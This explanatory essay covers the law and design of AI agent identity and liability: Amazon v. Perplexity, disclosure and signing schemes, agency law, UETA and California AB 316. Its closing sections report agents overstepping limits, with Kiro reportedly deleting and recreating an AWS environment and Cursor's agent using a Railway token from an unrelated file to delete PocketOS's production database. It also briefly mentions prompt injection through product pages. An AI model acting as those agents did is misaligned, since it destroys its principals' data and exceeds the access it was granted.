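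On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept using Facebook to send messages, with users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold during the appeal.

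A three-judge panel vacated the injunction on 4 August. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally "accessed" its computers. The panel reasoned as follows:

1. To access a computer, someone must enter the system or a part of it, such as a file or database.
2. The law punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, which means a person or an organization. Comet's agent is a tool, so the agent itself can't violate the law.
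3. The browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that computer and send instructions to the agent, but they don't communicate directly with Amazon.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon's computers with the agent's help, and Perplexity does not.

The panel cited the rule of lenity in support, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, even though California may define access more broadly. Smith added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

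The last step in the reasoning is the most open to challenge. Screenshots and instructions are enough to steer an agent through a website, and Smith left open whether Perplexity could control the agent enough to gain entry itself. An agent running in a browser on its vendor's computers would be a harder case, because the vendor's machine would contact the shop. The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, noting that the earlier court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook.

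The court's reasoning doesn't depend on whether the agent identified itself. If Comet had announced its agent on every page, the user would still have been the one accessing Amazon's computers. So the ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide or require them to disclose anything. It also doesn't match the technical definition of impersonation, since a court could attribute a purchase to Alice even if the credential also identified her agent.

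| Question | Position after the August ruling |
|---|---|
| Did Perplexity break the computer-access laws? | Probably not, on the evidence so far |
| Would the answer change if the vendor had more control over the agent? | Open |
| Can Amazon restrict agents through its terms of service? | The ruling doesn't prevent it |
| Must an agent announce itself? | Not decided |
| Can Perplexity be liable on other grounds, such as tort law? | Open |

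In Amazon's case over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the panel judged only Amazon's likelihood of success and limited its holding to the record in that case. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that Amazon can't use computer-crime laws to exclude agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, and the August ruling stayed in place.

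### Amazon turns to contract law

On 21 September, Amazon accused Perplexity in an amended complaint of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. If the contradiction is about contact between the two companies' servers, it could undermine the third step of the panel's reasoning. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods, which stay in secure storage. *Amazon is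 blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too. Amazon says it recognized Muse without any disclosure, so withholding disclosure may not protect users for long from a shop determined to detect their agents.

People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use, to which Amazon's customers had agreed. The tool argument therefore has a drawback for the people it is meant to protect. If Alice, rather than her agent, accesses the shop, she may also be breaking its terms, and the shop could close her account. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's (2026) analysis in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks what legal exposure Perplexity's users now have. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against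 RMG, which, as he reads the facts, supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. Amazon might likewise succeed against Perplexity on other grounds.

Goldman sees no easy answer to this conflict. Website operators need the power to exclude programs so that they can resist attacks, but they will claim more of that power than they should. If every website could enforce its own conditions against visitors, ordinary people could face serious liability just for visiting a site without checking whether they had permission.

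### Revealing some of the truth

The simplest way for an agent to reveal only part of its identity is to send a label that marks it as software without naming it or its user. The shop could then set a separate speed limit for agents, ask Alice to confirm an expensive purchase, or offer the agent a plain list of prices. Flanagan notes that services might treat agents better if they recognized them. Because all agents would use the same label, it would be of little help in linking Alice's purchases to her prescriptions.

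The label does remove her protection against blocking, because a shop can use it to refuse every agent that carries it. It could also reveal her disability if few other customers used agents. The shop would have to trust the label, and a criminal's agent would leave it out, so blocking all labelled agents would mostly exclude the honest ones.

Another approach gives the user a different pseudonym at each service. Bertocci's token format permits this, so an authorization server could call Alice `k82` at the shop and `p17` at the pharmacy. Each service could recognize her when she returned, and a court could ask the authorization server who she was, but the two services couldn't match her by identifier. The agent would also need a different name at each service, because if both tokens had `home-agent-77` in `act`, the services could match that instead.

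Pseudonyms work poorly for buying a kettle, because the shop needs a delivery address and a payment card, and either can link Alice's accounts. They work better for services that need neither, such as a news archive. With pseudonyms, a service that bans an abusive customer can't warn other services about her. A new pseudonym for every token would protect Alice further, but a service couldn't count her requests or remember her settings. In either case, the authorization server learns which services she uses.

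A vendor can also have its agents sign their web requests. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines how, and a proposal called Web Bot Auth applies it to automated visitors to websites. The signatures work much as they do in DPoP, except that the vendor publishes the public key at its own web address, where the shop can look it up. A valid signature is good evidence that the request came from something with access to the vendor's key, whereas any program can copy a user-agent string.

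If all the vendor's agents share one key, the shop learns which company's software is visiting but not which customer sent it. That protects Alice's privacy, but after an incident the shop would need the vendor's records to find the agent responsible. A key for each agent would solve this, but it would also give data brokers a permanent identifier.

Signatures are awkward for agents like Comet's that run on the user's computer, because the user could extract a shared private key from it. The vendor could keep the key on its own server and sign each request there, but it would then learn every address the agent visited. Signatures would also let shops discriminate between agents more reliably. A shop could admit only agents from companies that pay it, which would shut out a small developer with a valid signature. A signature also doesn't show that Alice authorized the purchase. Flanagan writes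 that knowing which software sent a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

For ordinary shopping in Alice's own account, a truthful label without a permanent identifier seems the best default. It meets most of the shop's needs for managing traffic and confirming purchases, and exposes little about her. A bank transfer could also justify requiring a signature and a named agent, since a mistake could lose her more money. But as long as a shop can refuse every labelled agent while promoting its own agent, developers will have a strong incentive to leave the label out. A duty to disclose would be much easier to defend if the law also limited a shop's power to exclude agents merely because they compete with it.

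## Who is responsible when the agent causes harm?

Suppose Alice tells her shopping agent to buy a kettle that costs less than $50 and doesn't connect to the internet. The agent orders a $240 kettle with its own app, and the shop ships it. Flanagan asks who is responsible when an agent exceeds its budget or buys something its user ruled out, and considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Smaller mishaps have already happened. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* article by a writer whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

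"Responsible" can mean three different things here:

- A party causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without something that party did.
- A party is at fault if it intended the harm or didn't take reasonable care to avoid it.
- A party is liable if the law makes it pay for the harm or put it right.

Alice and the agent she set to work both caused the wrong purchase. Possibly nobody was at fault, because her instruction was clear and the vendor had tested the agent well. Somebody still has to pay for the $240 kettle, and the law sometimes makes a party pay even when it was not at fault. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and trained them carefully.

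### What each token adds to the case

Six parties might be held responsible for harm an agent causes, including the agent's operator (the company that runs it) and the developer of its model, which may be another company. The table assumes that the service logs everything in the token.

| Party | Token that identifies only the user | Composite token | What neither token shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | the request used her authority | the same, and an agent made the request | what she told the agent, and whether she checked its work |
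| Employer | the request came through an employee's account | an agent made it, perhaps one the company supplied | whether the company set sensible limits |
| Agent's operator | nothing | the agent's name, which may lead to the operator | whether the operator tested the agent or warned its users |
| Model developer | nothing | usually nothing | which model ran, and whether a flaw in it caused the harm |
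| Service | it received a valid credential | it could also tell that an agent was asking | whether a careful service would have refused |
| Person who planted instructions | nothing | nothing | the planted text, and who wrote it |

The composite token is most useful against the operator, because it gives the victim a lead, but it is much weaker evidence of fault. If Alice had typed "any kettle will do", her agent would have presented the same token. An operator that tests its agents against prompt injection could also obtain a token identical to that of an operator that doesn't. To judge how careful each party was, a court would need the agent's records, the operator's test results and perhaps the company's policies.

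*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cryptographic identity system in which a delegation ties an agent's actions to a human owner, creating what the paper calls "non-repudiable liability". The system is meant partly to stop owners from disowning their agents. A signature is good evidence against such an owner, but Alice doesn't deny that the agent is hers, and her signature on a general delegation doesn't settle her claim that she didn't want this kettle.

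Their design also ties collateral to the agent's actions in advance. This could help more with small losses than the signature does, since a victim could be sure of some money without first finding the owner. The parties would still need a rule for when to pay the victim.

### Why the software is not a legal agent

The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as a buyer who places orders for a company. The American Law Institute defines the relationship as one in which a person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. Lawyers call the first person the principal, a narrower use of the word than in computer security.

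The representative can have two kinds of authority:

- Actual authority exists when the representative reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that she wants the act done.
- Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the representative has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who can't know what a principal said in private, but it must come from something the principal said or did. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* says it can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Lampson and colleagues treated quoting in much the same way, since a program's statement that it acts for Alice is not evidence from Alice.

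An AI agent can't be the principal or the agent in a legal agency relationship. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that both must be legal persons, and a computer program can't hold rights or owe obligations. The common law treats the program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way its user never anticipated, the consequences for her under agency law are the same as with any other faulty equipment.

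Employers have a defence when an employee goes on what lawyers call a "frolic", acting purely for her own purposes. DeMott says that a malfunctioning program is not comparable to an employee on a frolic. So if Alice's assistant exports the customer list at 02:00 and the customers sue, her company can't use this defence.

But the company could try that argument about Alice. If only her name is in the log, the company might claim that she took the list to sell it, outside the scope of her job, and so it isn't liable. A composite token tied to the assistant's key would make this much harder to argue, because it would point to a tool the company had given her. The customers might still win on other grounds, such as poor security, but Alice's job and reputation could depend on whether the assistant also appears in the log.

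The operator is usually a company, so unlike its software it can be a legal agent. If it agreed to shop on Alice's behalf and under her control, it would owe her loyalty and would have to stay within the authority she gave it. Selling her a subscription may not amount to such an agreement. DeMott describes a case in which a sponsor gave a website operator $8,000 but had no right to control what he published. The court found no agency relationship between them. A user who pays for an AI agent but has little say in how the operator runs it may likewise have no agency relationship with the operator.

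Desai and Riedl conclude that courts and companies shouldn't apply agency law directly to software. They would instead use it as a list of harms to prevent by technical means, including limits in the interfaces that agents call. They also want developers to train models to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science. This is sensible advice for preventing a wrong purchase, but it doesn't determine who pays if an agent makes one.

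### Electronic agents and the autonomy defence

US law on electronic contracts has dealt with automated buyers since before AI agents existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a model law for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

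The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Alice's shopping agent fits this well. Three provisions then bear on her kettle:

1. Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was her act. The official comments include the acts of her electronic agent, so the law doesn't ascribe the order to a machine.
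2. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machines.
3. Section 9 also leaves the effect of the order to the circumstances, including any agreement between the parties.

A person can prove attribution in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A shop could therefore use Alice's valid login to argue that the order was hers. According to the comments, the weight of such evidence depends on the strength of the procedure, so a token tied to a key should count for more than a bearer token.

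The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its programming, but foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. Alice's lawyer might argue that a model that disregards a clear instruction has gone beyond what a tool does, but that argument seems weak. Alice used the agent to shop, and under the act, the intention behind a contract can come from how an agent is used as well as how it is programmed. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* also treated a shopping agent as its user's tool, though under a different law.

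California has gone further for lawsuits over harm. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, the bill that added the section, became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The law removes one defence but doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The victim still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. If planted text on a product page led the agent to buy the wrong kettle, the agent's vendor could blame whoever planted it. But the vendor would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because prompt injection is well known.

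AB 316 covers users as well as companies. If Alice's agent damaged somebody's records and the owner sued her in California, she could not defend herself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. A composite token that identified the agent would therefore not by itself clear her of liability, but it could help her find the operator and argue that the operator was partly at fault.

A Canadian dispute had a similar result. As South and colleagues recount it, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave to a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its digital systems. Some companies don't make this argument. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose AI tools misquoted prices to customers, and who honoured those prices.

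### Who pays for the wrong kettle?

If Alice had sent a human shopper with the same instructions, he would have had no actual authority to spend $240. She might still have to pay if she had led the shop to believe that he could buy whatever the household needed.

DeMott's example is *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, decided in 1917. Edison's company wanted singers to perform at recitals that would show how accurate its recordings were. Its representative had authority only to offer them pay that depended on each recital's revenue, but he hired them on the usual unconditional terms. The company was bound by those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit on his authority.

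When the agent is software, the shop doesn't need to rely on apparent authority, because the order counts as Alice's own act. She probably owes the $240, although she may be able to return the kettle under the shop's ordinary policy. This is true whether the agent used her session or presented a composite token with permission to place orders. In both cases, the shop didn't see her instruction about the price.

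Under agency law, if a seller deals with a representative without knowing that he acts for someone else, the hidden principal can't use private instructions to escape the deal. This rule doesn't fit impersonation exactly, because there the seller knows about the principal but not the representative. But the reason for the rule applies at least as strongly, since the shop had no reason to ask what limits Alice had set.

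A composite token could even cause Alice to lose a legal protection. Section 10 of the electronic transactions act lets an individual undo a mistake she makes while dealing with a shop's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The act's comments limit this protection to errors by individuals. If Alice's agent makes the mistake, she has to rely on an agreed security procedure or the general law of mistake.

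Under impersonation, a dishonest Alice could say that she had clicked the wrong kettle herself, and the shop might be unable to prove that she hadn't. With a composite token, the shop could prove it. In practice the difference will often be small, because a page that asks the buyer to confirm the order gives her the required chance to correct it, so Alice could not use the rule even if she had clicked the wrong kettle herself.

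She could also try to recover the money from the operator, if she can get the agent's record of her instruction.

### Could a token put the shop on notice?

Suppose the token had included a signed limit of $50 per order, and the shop's server had verified the signature but ignored the limit and accepted the $240 order. Alice would then have a better argument, because the shop had the information it needed to stop the purchase. South and colleagues suggest that verifiable delegation can reduce the need to rely on apparent authority, and works like the security procedures that the electronic transactions act encourages parties to agree on.

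The argument from apparent authority would only be an analogy, since the agent is software, but it is a good one. A shop can't reasonably believe that a representative may spend $240 when his written authority stops at $50. The same reasoning could apply after Alice withdraws the agent's access. Under the Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, but it ends once an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the representative still has permission. A shop that skipped an easy check for revoked tokens would have a weaker case that its belief was reasonable.

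Section 10 offers a more direct route. It applies if the following conditions hold:

1. Alice and the shop agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors.
2. Alice's side followed it, here by sending the signed limit.
3. The shop didn't follow it, here by failing to compare the price with the limit.
4. The comparison would have caught the error.

Alice could then avoid the effect of the mistaken order. The drafters wanted the loss to fall on the party best placed to prevent it. Their comments cover machine errors as well as human ones.

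The first condition is the hardest to meet, because a shop that receives a limit it never promised to read hasn't agreed to a procedure. Section 10 also concerns errors in the transmission of records between parties, and the agent may have transmitted its order for the wrong kettle without error. One of the drafters' examples helps Alice. In it, a buyer orders 100 widgets, and the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000 on the way to the seller. An agent that turns "less than $50" into a $240 order has done something similar, but a court might see its choice as a separate decision made before transmission.

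Without an agreed procedure, Alice could rely on the general law of mistake. A mistaken buyer can sometimes escape a contract if she didn't bear the risk of the mistake and the seller had reason to know about it. A limit in the token is good evidence that the shop had reason to know, but the shop could argue that Alice took the risk by using an agent. The act forbids the parties from contracting out of the law of mistake here, but not from changing the rule on agreed procedures.

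Naming the agent without stating any limit has much less effect. DeMott describes a case in which a man emailed the railway company CSX to buy old railcars for scrap, using an address at the domain of Recovery Express, a company that had let him use its email system. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and CSX sued Recovery Express. The court held that a company email address shows some association with the company, but not authority to buy railcars for it. Otherwise, even a night watchman with an email address could commit the company to such deals.

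Like that address, an agent's name in `act` shows the shop that the agent is associated with Alice, but not how much it may spend. A permission to place orders is stronger evidence of the agent's authority and helps the shop. The name might matter if the order is strange enough, such as 40 kettles at three in the morning, because the shop would know that software had chosen them and could ask Alice to confirm.

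The likely results between Alice and the shop are as follows, leaving aside returns and any claim against the operator:

| Credential | What the shop could know | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's session | Alice's account placed an order | Alice |
| Composite token with permission to order | her agent placed it | Alice |
| Composite token with a $50 limit, which the shop never agreed to check | the order exceeds the limit | uncertain |
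| Composite token with a $50 limit, which the shop agreed to check | the order exceeds the limit | the shop, if section 10 covers the error |
| User-only token with the same limit and agreement | the order exceeds the limit | the shop, if section 10 covers the error |

The last two rows have the same result because the spending limit, rather than the agent's name, puts the shop on notice. In practice, the limit and the name will often appear together, since a user has little reason to put a spending limit in a credential that only she uses.

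Limits can also protect the shop. If the agent had bought a $45 kettle with an app, the shop could reply that the order met the only limit in the token. The shop never received Alice's other instruction, to avoid kettles that connect to the internet. A server can easily compare two prices, but it can't reliably enforce a wish for "nothing gimmicky". Users would therefore bear the losses from any wish that nobody had turned into a checkable rule. If reading limits exposed shops to new losses, some shops would refuse tokens that contained limits.

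### Amazon's Kiro and the deleted environment

In two disputes over damage by coding agents, there was very little doubt about which software had acted. The first concerns Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the four said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

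Kiro reportedly worked with an operator's permissions, and nobody else had to review its changes, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The public accounts don't include the logs, so it isn't clear whether the logs listed the engineer, Kiro or both.

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The company also denied a claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

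Both explanations of the December outage can be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and somebody at Amazon may have given it too much access. A senior AWS employee quoted in the report called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which is a criticism of the people who allowed them. Amazon was responsible either way, because it both developed and used Kiro. But it had a commercial reason to blame the permissions rather than Kiro, because it sells Kiro to other companies.

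Identifying Kiro in the log would not have settled this argument, because Amazon didn't deny in its reply that Kiro had made the change. Giving Kiro a separate identity might have helped earlier, if it had led someone to decide what Kiro should be able to delete. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live production systems, which can stop a destructive change whether an engineer or an agent proposes it.

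### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

In late April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one call deleted both the database and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

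According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, so it searched PocketOS's code for a way to do that and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, but Railway tokens of that type couldn't be limited to particular actions, so this one could also delete data.

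The credential was therefore the company's own, and Railway had no sign that an agent was using it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have" (a CI job is an automated script that builds or deploys software). PocketOS could still tell what had happened because it had the agent's account. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that markets AI safety faster than it delivers it. The "confession" should carry little weight as an account of motive, because a model can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its conduct, and the record of its calls is better evidence.

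Railway recovered the database with all of the customer's data. It also changed its interface so that a volume deleted by a program can be restored within 48 hours. Those deletions used to take effect immediately, while people who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it.

Several parties could share the fault. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it, the agent used the token for a purpose nobody had approved, and Railway offered no narrower token and no way to undo the deletion. The argument about notice would not have helped PocketOS much, because the token had no separate scopes and Railway could not tell from it that it was only for domains.

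A composite token might have prevented the deletion if Railway had required one from every agent and refused deletions by agents. But as long as ordinary tokens worked, giving Cursor its own named credential would probably have changed nothing, because the agent could still have found and used the other token.
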